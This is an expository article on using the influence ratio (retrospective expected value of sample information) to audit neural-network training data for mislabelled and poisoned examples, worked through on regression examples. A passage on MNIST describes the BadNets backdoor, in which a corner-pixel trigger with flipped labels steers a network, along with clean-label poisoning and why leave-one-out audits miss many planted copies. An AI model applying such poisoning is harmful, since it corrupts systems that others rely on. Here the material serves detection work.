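# Expected value of sample information as a screen for mislabelled and poisoned training data

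## What a data audit looks for

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average reduction in loss that a decision-maker expects from data not yet seen. Decision theorists developed it in the mid-twentieth century to judge whether an experiment is worth running. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (Parsons and Bao, 2018) applies it to data already collected. It divides the amount a piece of data moved an estimate by the amount it was expected to, given the rest of the data. A large ratio means that the data moved the estimate more than expected, which may mean that the data are bad or that the model is wrong.

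A data audit searches a neural network's training data for bad examples, such as mislabelled or poisoned ones. Nobody can read a large training corpus, so an auditor needs a score that puts suspicious examples near the top of a list, and then reads down the list until time or money runs out. Parsons and Bao tried expected value of sample information on sixteen years of American employment figures and on HIV surveillance from clinics in Swaziland, but a neural network learns from far more data than that.

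### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters; call them θ. A loss function L(z, θ) gives a number for how badly the model does on the example z. For a classifier the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. (Decision theorists use the same word for the cost of a wrong decision, which need not be the same number.) Training looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

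$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

The gradient of the loss on one example gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training algorithms move the parameters in many small steps in the opposite direction. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, but individual gradients need not be zero because they can cancel out.

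Removing one training example shifts the minimum of the average loss, so the parameters move. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss, which is described by the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for each parameter. The parameters move less in directions where the loss curves steeply than in directions where it is nearly flat. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, work with small language models of around 10⁸ parameters, for which the Hessian has around 10¹⁶ entries. They also warn that this picture is idealised, because engineers rarely train a network all the way to the minimum, and its loss surface is often flat or bends downward in some directions.

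### Four sevens

Four hypothetical sevens in MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, can illustrate the kinds of example that an audit may flag.

An intact image of another digit that is labelled 1 by accident is a mislabelled example. MNIST contains such errors, although most researchers had assumed it had none. *Confident Learning* (2019) found some using a small network and cross-validation, in which the network scores only images held back from its training. It ranked the images by the probability the network gave to their assigned labels, lowest first, and several labels at the top of the list were plainly wrong.

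Another seven has a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and, again, a wrong label. It is poisoned, meaning that somebody altered it on purpose to change what the model does. *BadNets* (2017) reports this experiment. The researchers copied training digits, lit the corner pixel, gave the copies the label of some other digit and added them to the training set. They tried ninety versions of the attack, one for each combination of true digit and false label. The network's error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so testing on clean images would not have caught the attack. On images with the bright pixel, which is called the trigger, the network gave the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time.

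Mislabelled and poisoned examples differ in intent, which the data doesn't record. A 7 labelled 1 looks the same whether an annotator made a mistake or an attacker changed the label. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such label flipping as one of several poisoning methods. Poisoned examples can also have correct labels. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines a clean-label attack as one in which a human judge would agree with the label of every altered example.

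The next example, a seven, has the right label but a damaged image. *MNIST-C* (2019) applies fifteen kinds of damage to MNIST digits, including fog, motion blur and a vertical stripe in which light and dark are swapped. Whether such an example is bad depends on the job, since a network that must read digits through a dirty lens could benefit from training on some damaged images.

A seven with a bar through its stem may be correctly labelled even in a collection where hardly anyone writes it that way, and deleting it would be a mistake. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured how much such examples contribute to accuracy. They looked for training images that a network classifies correctly largely because those images were in its training set. About 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, met their threshold. Removing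 them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has few such images because its digits vary less and each class has many examples. Among the images that depended most on being in the training set, Feldman and Zhang found both atypical pictures and wrongly labelled ones.

The main difficulty for any screen is telling mislabelled examples from useful examples of rare groups. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, concludes on theoretical grounds that the two are statistically indistinguishable during training. If so, a score computed from training alone can at best flag both for a human to review.

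### Surprising, or important?

A high score might mean that an example is surprising or that it matters. Fitting a straight line to a few points shows the difference.

A small dataset has nine points at x = 1, 2, … 9, with heights 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, 5, 8, 7 and 10. The least-squares line, which has the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps to the points, is y = x, and the points scatter about one unit around it. A tenth point is then added and the line is fitted again. The new point's residual here is the gap between its height and the height predicted by the line through the other nine.

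Suppose the tenth point is at (5, 10), in the middle of the others and five units too high. A typical miss there is about 1.1 units, so the point is surprising. It is still close to harmless, because the new line keeps its slope and rises by only half a unit. Among a thousand points, the line would have risen by 0.005 units.

Moving the point to (25, 22) puts it three units below the line, but far to the right, where nine scattered points fix the line only loosely. A miss of three units is roughly what one should expect there. The point is still influential, because it lowers the slope from 1 to 0.87 and the prediction at x = 25 by 2.6 units.

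At (25, 10) it is both. The miss is fifteen units, five times the typical one, and the slope collapses to 0.36.

| Tenth point | Residual from the other nine | Typical miss there | Slope after refit | Sum of squared changes in the ten fitted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 10) | +5 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| (25, 22) | −3 | 3.0 | 0.87 | 7.8 |
| (25, 10) | −15 | 3.0 | 0.36 | 196 |

The two points at x = 25 have the same leverage, which is how strongly an example can pull the fit because of its inputs, whatever its label. A point at (25, 25) would have the same leverage but leave the line where it was, because its residual would be zero. An example needs both leverage and a residual to influence the fit, though a lot of one can make up for little of the other.

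The same pattern appears in real data. In the employment figures for 1947 to 1962, Parsons and Bao found that 1951 moved the fit most, and far more than expected from the other years. The second most influential year, 1962, was reasonably close to the value predicted from the other years. The figures for 1950 and 1956 were surprising but had too little leverage to move the fit much. Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, called the number of proposed measures for this "bewilderingly large" and concluded that three of them, with some graphs, are enough.

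An auditor who sees only the final line, fitted with the tenth point included, can misjudge how harmful that point is. With the point at (25, 10), the line passes through 11.9 at x = 25, so the point misses it by only 1.9 units. The nearly harmless point at (5, 10) misses its line by 4.5. A point with enough leverage pulls the line toward itself, which shrinks its own residual. The problem is more extreme in neural networks. Feldman and Zhang note that standard training typically reaches 95 to 100% accuracy on the training set, including outliers and wrong labels. A small loss on a training example is therefore weak evidence that its label is right.

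### The leave-one-out refit

The direct cure is to train again without the example and see what changes. This is the leave-one-out refit. Write θ*₋z for the parameters that result from training without z, and φ for whatever output the auditor cares about. The effect of z is then

$$I_{\text{LOO}}(z) = \phi(\theta^*_{-z}) - \phi(\theta^*)$$

Most researchers, including Sindlinger and colleagues, take φ to be the loss on one query, such as a particular answer to a particular prompt. A positive value means that removing z raises the loss on the query, so z had been supporting the answer. The query can also be z itself, in which case the loss after refitting without z measures how well the rest of the data predict z's label.

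Refitting a line through ten points without each point in turn takes almost no time. For a network, auditing n examples this way takes n + 1 complete trainings, and even that is too few because training is random. Two runs on identical data start from different parameters and process the examples in a different order, which can easily change the result more than removing one example does. The auditor therefore has to average over many runs. Feldman and Zhang calculate that direct estimates for 50,000 examples, with a standard deviation below 0.1 in the probability of a correct answer, would take millions of trainings.

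*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of removing individual training examples, on a very small scale. The researchers trained GPT2-small, a language model from 2019, on 1,024 short sequences of text, then repeated the training without each of 50 sequences in turn. Each of the 50 random seeds needed one full run and 50 reduced ones, for a total of 2,550 runs. Doing the same for all 232,585 blocks of text in the larger corpus that the sequences came from would take about 11.6 million runs. Developers train current language models on billions to trillions of tokens (word fragments), and a single run is already a major expense.

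The leave-one-out refit is therefore the reference answer that methods needing less compute try to approximate, but it has limits. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that randomness in training makes this reference noisy, so a method that agrees with it more closely may not be better at finding the relevant examples. A more important weakness for poison is that removing examples one at a time can miss their combined effect. If an attacker plants a thousand copies of the digit with the bright pixel, a refit without one of them still has 999 to learn from, and the trigger will almost certainly still work. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for tracing model behaviour back to training data, relies on the assumption that the effect of removing a set is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each example, which is a poor assumption for a thousand near-identical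 copies.

### Scoring a ranking

An audit method returns a ranking, so comparing methods requires a way to score rankings. Suppose an auditor ranks ten digits from most to least suspicious, and three of them are bad, counting the foggy seven. The mislabelled seven comes first, the barred seven second (a false alarm), the poisoned seven third and the foggy seven sixth. The other six digits are ordinary.

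Precision is the share of the inspected examples that are bad. Recall is the share of the bad examples that the inspection has reached. Both change as the auditor reads down the list:

| Inspected so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest one bad? | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
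| Recall | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Plotting precision against recall gives a curve, and AUPRC is the area under it. The usual way to compute it is to average the precision at each place where a bad example turns up: (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50) / 3, or 0.72. A perfect ranking scores 1. In a long list a random ranking scores about the share of bad examples, so an AUPRC of 0.3 is excellent if one example in a thousand is bad and worthless if three in ten are. (Ten items are too few for that rule. Random orderings of this list average 0.45.)

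Some studies instead report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a single cut-off. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) use it in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*. They set the cut-off at the number of bad examples, which they know because they planted them. On the list above, that means stopping after three, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A real auditor doesn't know how many examples are bad and has to choose where to stop.

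Precision on natural errors can be low. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), an automatic method flagged 100 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, and human checkers confirmed 15 as errors, a precision of 15%. In CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs, it flagged 2,235 of 10,000 test images and they confirmed 585, a precision of 26%. Both results are still far better than checking images at random, since the confirmed errors make up only 0.15% and 5.85% of the two test sets.

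A score that measures influence alone will rank the point at (25, 22) above the one at (5, 10), directing the auditor to data that merely have leverage. Dividing observed influence by expected influence should correct for that. This is easy for a straight line, because refitting takes almost no computation, but in a neural network the auditor has only estimates of influence, made without refitting. Can the ratio still screen for bad training data when it relies on these estimates?

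## The value of data before and after it is seen

The influence ratio comes from decision theory, where the value of data is how much they improve a choice. A decision problem has a set of possible actions, an unknown quantity θ, and a loss ℓ(a, θ), which measures how bad action a is when the true value is θ. This loss is distinct from the training loss L. The decision-maker holds a probability distribution for θ and takes the action with the smallest expected loss, called the Bayes action. Estimation is a special case in which the action is the number reported and the loss depends on how far that number is from θ.

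In a hypothetical example, a regulator must approve or reject a drug. The loss is 10 units for approving a drug that doesn't work, 5 for rejecting one that works, and 0 for a correct decision. The regulator thinks the drug works with probability 0.6. The expected loss is then 0.4 × 10 = 4 for approval and 0.6 × 5 = 3 for rejection, so the Bayes action is to reject.

### Planning a study

The regulator could run a trial first. Suppose it succeeds 80% of the time if the drug works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a success would raise the probability that the drug works from 0.6 to 0.857, and the regulator would approve. A failure would lower it to 0.273, and the regulator would reject, as before.

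Write Y for the result, a₀ for the action chosen without it and a_Y for the action chosen with it. The value of sample information is the loss that the result saves, ℓ(a₀, θ) − ℓ(a_Y, θ). This can be negative, since a useless drug may succeed in the trial by luck. Nobody knows θ or Y in advance, so the planner averages over both:

$$\text{EVSI}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a_0, \theta) - \ell(a_Y, \theta)\big]$$

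Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out this quantity in 1961 as a way to choose between experiments. For the drug, the expected loss without a trial is 3. With a trial, the regulator approves a useless drug with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and rejects a working one with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The expected loss is then 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The EVSI is 1.6, and the trial is worth running if it costs less than that. EVSI is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the result.

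Parsons, Niu and Bao (2020) note in *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* that the definition assumes the planner and the analyst share one prior and one model, and that the analyst takes the Bayes action. The standard theory does not cover a regulator who plans the trial with an optimistic prior and analyses it with a sceptical one, or one who follows a risk-averse rule.

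### After the result is known

An auditor already has the data. Split them into Y₂, the part under test, which may be one example or many, and Y₁, the rest. Let a₁ be the Bayes action given Y₁ alone and a₁₂ the Bayes action given everything. The saving from Y₂ is S = ℓ(a₁, θ) − ℓ(a₁₂, θ), and there are two ways to average it:

$$\text{expected influence} = \mathbb{E}[S \mid Y_1] \qquad\qquad \text{observed influence} = \mathbb{E}[S \mid Y_1, Y_2]$$

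The first average treats Y₂ as still unknown, so both θ and a₁₂ vary. It is the ordinary EVSI of a study that would collect Y₂ when Y₁ is already known. The second average uses the observed value of Y₂, so only θ is uncertain.

In the drug example, Y₁ is whatever evidence the probability of 0.6 was based on, and Y₂ is the trial. After a success, rejection has an expected loss of 4.29 and approval 1.43, so the observed influence is 2.86. After a failure, the observed influence is zero because the regulator would have rejected the drug without the trial, even though it has learned a good deal about the drug.

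The statistician Peter Kempthorne had reached the observed influence in 1986 by asking what it would cost to leave data out. Vidal and Castro (2010), in *Influential observations in the independent Student-t measurement error model*, describe Kempthorne's criterion as the extra expected loss from excluding Y₂ when it does follow the same model as the rest:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(a_1, \theta) \mid Y_1, Y_2] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(a_{12}, \theta) \mid Y_1, Y_2]$$

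The difference between two averages is the average of the difference, so this is again E[S | Y₁, Y₂]. Parsons and Bao recognised the connection and call the criterion retrospective EVSI.

Kempthorne also defined a measure for the opposite mistake. If Y₂ doesn't follow the model, the distribution to trust is the one based on Y₁ alone, and the cost of wrongly including Y₂ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(a_{12}, \theta) \mid Y_1] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(a_1, \theta) \mid Y_1]$$

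The cost of wrongly believing an example seems closer to what an auditor wants to know, since a mislabelled or poisoned example is one that shouldn't have been included. It can differ a lot from the cost of wrongly ignoring an example. If the trial succeeded, wrongly ignoring the result costs 2.86, while wrongly believing it costs 4 − 3 = 1. Under squared loss the two costs are equal, so an auditor doesn't have to choose between them.

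### Why the ratio averages 1

The influence ratio is

$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[S \mid Y_1, Y_2]}{\mathbb{E}[S \mid Y_1]}$$

Before Y₂ arrives, the numerator is a random quantity, because it depends on what Y₂ will be. The law of total expectation gives its average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[S \mid Y_1, Y_2] \;\big|\; Y_1\big] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid Y_1]$$

So the expected influence is the average of the observed influence. The trial succeeds with probability 0.56, and 0.56 × 2.86 + 0.44 × 0 = 1.6, which is the EVSI found earlier. The denominator depends only on Y₁ and stays fixed while Y₂ varies, so the ratio must average 1. For the drug it is 1.79 after a success and 0 after a failure. (If no possible Y₂ would change the action, both influences are zero and the ratio is undefined.)

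The average is over the values of Y₂ that the model predicts from Y₁. If the model is right and the data are good, ratios far above 1 are rare. A very large ratio can come from faults in Y₂, the model or Y₁. For example, a correct label in Y₂ can have a high ratio if most of the similar examples in Y₁ are mislabelled.

Multiplying the ratio by the expected influence gives back the observed influence. The journal version of Parsons and Bao's paper, *A unified approach for outliers and influential data detection* (2022), describes this as splitting influence into a leverage effect, which one could have expected, and an outlying effect, which is the surprise. Parsons and colleagues recommend looking at the observed influence and the ratio together:

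| | Ratio not high | Ratio high |
|---|---|---|
| **Observed influence low** | Usually nothing to investigate | Check for recording errors and violated assumptions, though the decision hardly depends on this part |
| **Observed influence high** | The part may simply be large, in which case split it further; if its inputs are unusual, ask whether the model applies to it | The most worrying case, because data that conflict with the rest are driving the conclusion |

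They add that very small ratios can matter too. A single small ratio matters mainly if someone may have fabricated the data, since invented numbers can fit a model too well. Many small ratios may mean that the model overestimates the noise or misses a real relationship between parts of the data.

### Squared loss

For an estimate, the usual loss is the squared error, ℓ(a, θ) = (a − θ)². If θ has mean m and variance v, the expected loss of reporting a is

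$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a - \theta)^2\big] = v + (a - m)^2$$

The Bayes action is therefore to report the mean. Let m₁ and m₁₂ be the means of θ given Y₁ and given all the data, and v₁ and v₁₂ the corresponding variances. Judged by all the data, reporting m₁₂ costs v₁₂, and reporting m₁ costs v₁₂ + (m₁ − m₁₂)². The difference is the observed influence:

$$\text{observed influence} = (m_{12} - m_1)^2$$

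This is the squared distance that Y₂ moved the estimate. Given Y₁ alone, the expected loss is v₁ for reporting m₁ and v₁ + (m₁₂ − m₁)² for reporting m₁₂. The difference between them is the same squared distance, so Kempthorne's two losses agree under squared error. Vidal and Castro prove this for several unknowns at once, using a matrix of weights to set how much an error in each one matters.

The expected influence is the average of the squared movement, given Y₁. By the law of total expectation, m₁₂ averages m₁, so the movement averages zero. (A decision-maker who knew which way new data would push the estimate should have moved it already.) The average square of a quantity with mean zero is its variance, hence

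$$\text{expected influence} = \text{Var}(m_{12} \mid Y_1) \qquad\qquad R = \frac{(m_{12} - m_1)^2}{\text{Var}(m_{12} \mid Y_1)}$$

Under squared loss, the ratio is the square of the number of standard deviations the estimate moved. The expected influence also equals v₁ − E[v₁₂ | Y₁], the amount by which Y₂ should reduce the variance of θ on average.

### A tenth observation

Nine measurements of an unknown θ have an average of 0. The noise is normal with a known variance of 1, and the prior is flat, so no value of θ was favoured in advance. Given these measurements, θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/9.

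A tenth measurement y arrives. The estimate is the average of all ten, so it moves from 0 to y/10, and the observed influence is y²/100. Before the measurement, the uncertainty about y had two sources, the noise (variance 1) and the error in the first nine's average (variance 1/9). Its variance was therefore 10/9, and the expected influence is (10/9)/100 = 1/90, or 0.0111. This matches the expected reduction in variance, 1/9 − 1/10. The ratio is

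$$R = \frac{y^2/100}{1/90} = 0.9\,y^2$$

The square root of 0.9y² is y divided by its standard deviation, so the ratio follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. That gives the probability of a ratio at least as large when nothing is wrong:

| y | Movement of the estimate | Observed influence | Ratio | Probability of a ratio this large |
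|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 3.6 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 8.1 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 14.4 | 0.00015 |

The average of 1 is too low to use as a cut-off, because 32% of good measurements exceed it. Even a cut-off of 8.1 would flag about 44 of every 10,000 good measurements. If 10 in 10,000 measurements were bad and the screen caught them all, fewer than one in five flagged measurements would be bad.

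Usefully, the ratio hardly depends on how much other data there is. With 999 earlier measurements instead of nine, a new one at y = 3 would move the estimate by only 0.003, and its observed influence would be 10,000 times smaller. Its expected influence would be about 11,100 times smaller, so the ratio would rise from 8.1 to 9.0. The ratio can therefore pick out a bad example that has almost no effect on its own, but it doesn't show whether finding that example is worth the effort.

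The ratios depend heavily on the noise level that the model assumes. If the auditor tests each of n measurements in turn against the others, the average of the n ratios equals the sample variance divided by the assumed variance. For example, if the model assumes a variance of 4 and the sample variance is 1, the ratios average 0.25. Parsons and colleagues warn about this pattern of many small ratios.

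Extreme ratios are also more common when the noise variance is unknown. If the first nine measurements have a sample variance of 1, a tenth measurement of y = 3 gives a ratio of 6.1 under the usual uninformative prior. The probability of a value at least that far out is about 0.02, five times the probability when the variance is known.

The ratio also misses surprises that do not move the estimate. Suppose that two measurements arrive together after the first nine, one at 5 and the other at −5. Each is almost five standard deviations out, but the average stays at 0, so the ratio for the pair is 0. Testing them one at a time would expose both. Similarly, the ratio becomes less useful for finding outliers as the model becomes more resistant to them. Vidal and Castro use Student-t noise, which has heavier tails than normal noise, because extreme data easily distort a normal model. With such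 noise, a tenth measurement at y = 100 would hardly move the estimate, and its ratio would be close to 0.

### Several unknowns at once

When θ has several components, Y₂ may move the estimate in several directions. In the simplest case there are p of them, the movements are independent and normally distributed, and each contributes equally to the expected influence. The ratio is then the average of p squared standard normal variables:

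$$R = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} Z_j^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad pR \sim \chi^2_p$$

The tenth measurement is the case p = 1. Parsons and Bao give the scaling of the ratio R inconsistently in their preprint. In the main text, R/p follows the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, so R would average p². In the appendix, R is distributed as σ²/p times a chi-squared variable, where σ² is the noise variance, so R would average σ². Their proof requires R to average 1, as it does when pR follows the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom.

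What counts as a large ratio depends on the number of directions, p. A ratio of 3 or more has a probability of 0.08 when p is 1 and 0.0009 when p is 10, because an average of ten squares varies less than a single square. Ratios for one example and for a block of a hundred are therefore not directly comparable, even though both average 1.

If the directions contribute unequally, the chi-squared result no longer holds, although the average is still 1. Suppose one direction accounts for 99% of the expected influence and another for the remaining 1%. A movement of five standard deviations in the minor direction adds only 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 to the ratio, which is too little to notice. The choice of loss therefore determines which surprises the ratio can reveal, and an auditor who chooses a poor one may miss important surprises.

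### Computing the two influences

Few models have formulas as simple as y/10, so statisticians usually work with a large set of random draws from the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data. One set can be enough to estimate the observed influence. Vidal and Castro draw from the posterior given all the data and weight each draw in inverse proportion to the probability it assigns to Y₂. The weighted average of the draws estimates m₁ without a second fit.

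The expected influence is harder, because it concerns values of Y₂ that never occurred. The obvious approach is to simulate many of them and refit the model to each. Parsons and colleagues needed something faster to estimate the number of people who inject drugs in Ukraine from several conflicting data sources. They adapted a method that other researchers had devised in 2015 for choices among a few actions:

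1. Draw many values of θ from the posterior given Y₁.
2. For each, simulate a Y₂ that the model would produce if that θ were true.
3. Fit a flexible regression that predicts θ from the simulated Y₂.
4. Average the squared distance between the regression's predictions and m₁.

The regression can replace refitting because its prediction at any Y₂ approximates the estimate a refit would give. With the nine measurements, the simulated pairs of y and θ scatter around a line with slope 0.1, so the regression recovers the rule that the estimate moves by y/10. The average squared prediction is about 0.0111. Parsons and colleagues report that this method is often orders of magnitude faster than refitting, if a suitable regression is available.

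The method gets harder to use as the dataset grows. In the normal-mean example, the tenth measurement accounts for a tenth of the variance in the simulated θ, and the rest is scatter that the regression has to average away. After 999 earlier measurements, the next one accounts for only a thousandth of the variance, and after a million, about a millionth. Parsons and colleagues reduce the scatter by replacing each simulated θ with its average given the simulated data and the model's other unknowns, where that average is easy to compute. This helps in models that have a few convenient formulas, which neural networks lack.

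### Comparing whole distributions

Other Bayesian measures of influence compare the whole distribution of θ with and without Y₂. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D = \int p(\theta \mid Y_1, Y_2)\, \log \frac{p(\theta \mid Y_1, Y_2)}{p(\theta \mid Y_1)}\, d\theta$$

The divergence is zero if Y₂ changes nothing and grows as the two distributions move apart. For the tenth measurement at y = 3, it is 0.41. Vidal and Castro judge whether a divergence is large by comparing it with that of a biased coin. A coin that lands heads 75% of the time has a divergence of 0.14 from a fair one, so they call an observation influential if its divergence exceeds 0.14.

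That cut-off is based on a measurement's influence and does not account for which values are to be expected. After nine measurements, a tenth exceeds the cut-off if it is more than about 1.8 units from their average, as about 9% of good measurements would be. After 999, a new measurement would have to be about 17 units away. In a large dataset, the rule would miss almost every individual bad example.

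Dividing D by its expected value fixes this, and the theory already allows it. If the action is to report a whole distribution for θ, and the loss is the negative logarithm of its density at the true value, then the Bayes action is to report the posterior. The observed influence is then exactly the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, so D is Kempthorne's criterion with a different loss. The expected value of D for the tenth measurement is 0.053, so the ratio at y = 3 is 7.7, close to the 8.1 from squared loss.

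In *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, Plummer (2025) also compares influence with an expectation, but without deleting any observations. Local influence measures how fast the posterior changes as an observation's weight moves slightly away from 1. It equals the posterior variance of the observation's log-likelihood, a measure Millar and Stewart proposed in 2007. Leverage is the expected effect of giving a little weight to a replicate, an imaginary new observation with the same inputs. An observation whose influence is large compared with its leverage is an outlier. For the tenth measurement at y = 3, the local influence is 0.73 and the leverage is 0.1.

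Plummer's measures are easy to compute from draws that use all the data. In a linear model, however, a small change in an observation's weight understates the effect of deleting it, and the gap widens as leverage grows. The expectation also comes from a fit that includes the observation under test, so an outlier can distort the standard used to judge it. Parsons and Bao's denominator uses only the rest of the data, which avoids this problem as long as the rest doesn't contain more of the same errors.

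## What the ratio measures in linear regression

In linear regression, observed and expected influence both have exact formulas, which show what affects the influence ratio. The model treats each outcome yᵢ as xᵢᵀθ plus normal noise, where xᵢ is a list of inputs and θ has p coefficients, including the intercept. Least squares gives the estimate θ̂ from all n observations and θ̂₋ᵢ from all but observation i. With a flat prior, these are also the Bayes estimates.

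### Leverage and Cook's distance

If the rows of a matrix X hold the inputs, the leverage of observation i is

$$h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$$

The leverage of point i is the amount the fitted value ŷᵢ rises for each unit rise in yᵢ. It lies between 0 and 1, and the n leverages add up to p. In the earlier example of a line through ten points, a tenth point at x = 5 has a leverage of 0.10 and one at x = 25 has a leverage of 0.87. Raising the point at x = 25 by one unit would raise the line there by 0.87.

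Let eᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ be the residual from the fit to all the data, and dᵢ the residual from the fit to the other observations. Since a point pulls the line toward itself, dᵢ is the larger of the two, and dᵢ = eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). Including observation i moves the estimate by

$$\hat\theta - \hat\theta_{-i} = (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i \, d_i$$

A single regression therefore gives all n leave-one-out refits. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, relied on this shortcut to make a new measure of influence practical. Cook's distance is

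$$D_i = \frac{\lVert \hat y - \hat y_{-i} \rVert^2}{p\,s^2} = \frac{h_i\, d_i^2}{p\,s^2}$$

where ŷ and ŷ₋ᵢ are the n fitted values with and without observation i, and s² is the noise variance estimated from all the data. Cook wanted one number because an analyst otherwise has to weigh a residual and a leverage for every observation. The price is that different problems can get the same score. An observation with a leverage of 0.9 and a residual of one standard error has the same Cook's distance as one with a leverage of 0.25 and a residual of 5.2 standard errors. Cook would treat only the latter as an outlier, and would look at the inputs of the former to see why it matters.

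If the loss is the sum of squared errors in the n fitted values, the observed influence of observation i is the squared distance that it moved them, hᵢdᵢ². Parsons and Bao show that this is Cook's distance without the divisor ps². That divisor is the same for every observation, so the two measures rank the observations in a dataset identically.

Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, later described the distance as a basis for choosing which cases to inspect for gross errors. An auditor has the same task, but the distance reveals only errors that change the fit.

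### Expected influence and the cancellation of leverage

The expected influence is the mean of hᵢdᵢ² when xᵢ is known but yᵢ is hidden. The leverage hᵢ depends only on the inputs, so only dᵢ is uncertain. Its variance is the noise variance σ² plus the variance from uncertainty about the line at xᵢ, which is σ²hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). These add up to σ²/(1 − hᵢ), and multiplying by hᵢ gives an expected influence of σ²hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) if σ² is known. It rises with leverage, slowly at first and then without limit as hᵢ approaches 1.

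Usually σ² is unknown, and the other observations supply an estimate of it, s²₋ᵢ. Under the usual uninformative prior, dᵢ then follows a t distribution with n − p − 1 degrees of freedom, whose heavier tails make the variance somewhat larger:

$$\text{expected influence} = \frac{n-p-1}{n-p-3}\; s_{-i}^2\; \frac{h_i}{1-h_i}$$

(This needs at least four more observations than coefficients. With fewer, the variance is infinite.) Dividing the observed influence by the expected influence removes the factor hᵢ that they share:

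$$R_i = \frac{n-p-3}{n-p-1}\; t_i^2 \qquad\qquad t_i = \frac{e_i}{s_{-i}\sqrt{1-h_i}}$$

The quantity tᵢ is the externally studentised residual, which is the residual divided by its standard error, with the noise estimated from the other observations. Comparing it with a t distribution is the classical test for an outlier. The factor in front is the same for every observation, so the influence ratio ranks single observations in the same order as that test. Leverage enters only through tᵢ, where it corrects for a high-leverage point shrinking its own residual.

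For the line through ten points, p is 2 and the factor is 5/7:

| Tenth point | Leverage | Observed influence | Expected influence | t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 10) | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.18 | 4.4 | 14.1 |
| (25, 22) | 0.87 | 7.8 | 10.8 | −1.0 | 0.7 |
| (25, 10) | 0.87 | 196 | 10.8 | −5.0 | 18.1 |

The ratio ranks (5, 10) above (25, 22), the reverse of their order by observed influence. Cook's two observations with equal distances would also have different ratios, about 1 and 27 in a large dataset.

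Leaving the observation under test out of the noise estimate matters. The point at (25, 10) is five standard errors out when the noise is estimated from the other nine points, but only 2.5 when the estimate includes it. If the estimate includes the point under test, no point among ten can be more than 2.83 standard errors out, however bad it is.

Plummer's ratio of local influence to leverage uses a single fit to all the data, and leverage cancels less completely. In a linear model with known noise variance σ², an observation with raw residual eᵢ and leverage hᵢ has local influence eᵢ²hᵢ/σ² + hᵢ²/2. Dividing by hᵢ gives a ratio of eᵢ²/σ² + hᵢ/2, before a rescaling that is the same for every observation in a dataset. A high-leverage point pulls the fit towards itself, which shrinks eᵢ. With σ² set to 1.14, the estimate from the other nine points, the ratio is 17.8 for (5, 10) and only 3.7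 for (25, 10), although (25, 10) is further out of line with those nine. The two methods nearly agree when leverages are small, as they are for most observations in a large dataset.

### Other quadratic losses

An analyst may care about one coefficient, or about the prediction for one set of inputs, and not about all n fitted values. Any such preference corresponds to a loss (a − θ)ᵀW(a − θ), where the matrix W sets how much each kind of error matters. Write uᵢ for the vector (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ. The observation moves the estimate by uᵢdᵢ, so

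$$R_i = \frac{(u_i^\top W u_i)\; d_i^2}{(u_i^\top W u_i)\; \mathbb{E}[d_i^2 \mid Y_1]} = \frac{d_i^2}{\mathbb{E}[d_i^2 \mid Y_1]}$$

Here Y₁ is the rest of the data, as before. The inputs fix the direction uᵢ, and the outcome yᵢ determines only how far the estimate moves along it. The loss therefore multiplies observed and expected influence by the same number and cancels. (The exception is a loss that ignores the direction uᵢ altogether, which makes both influences zero and leaves the ratio undefined.)

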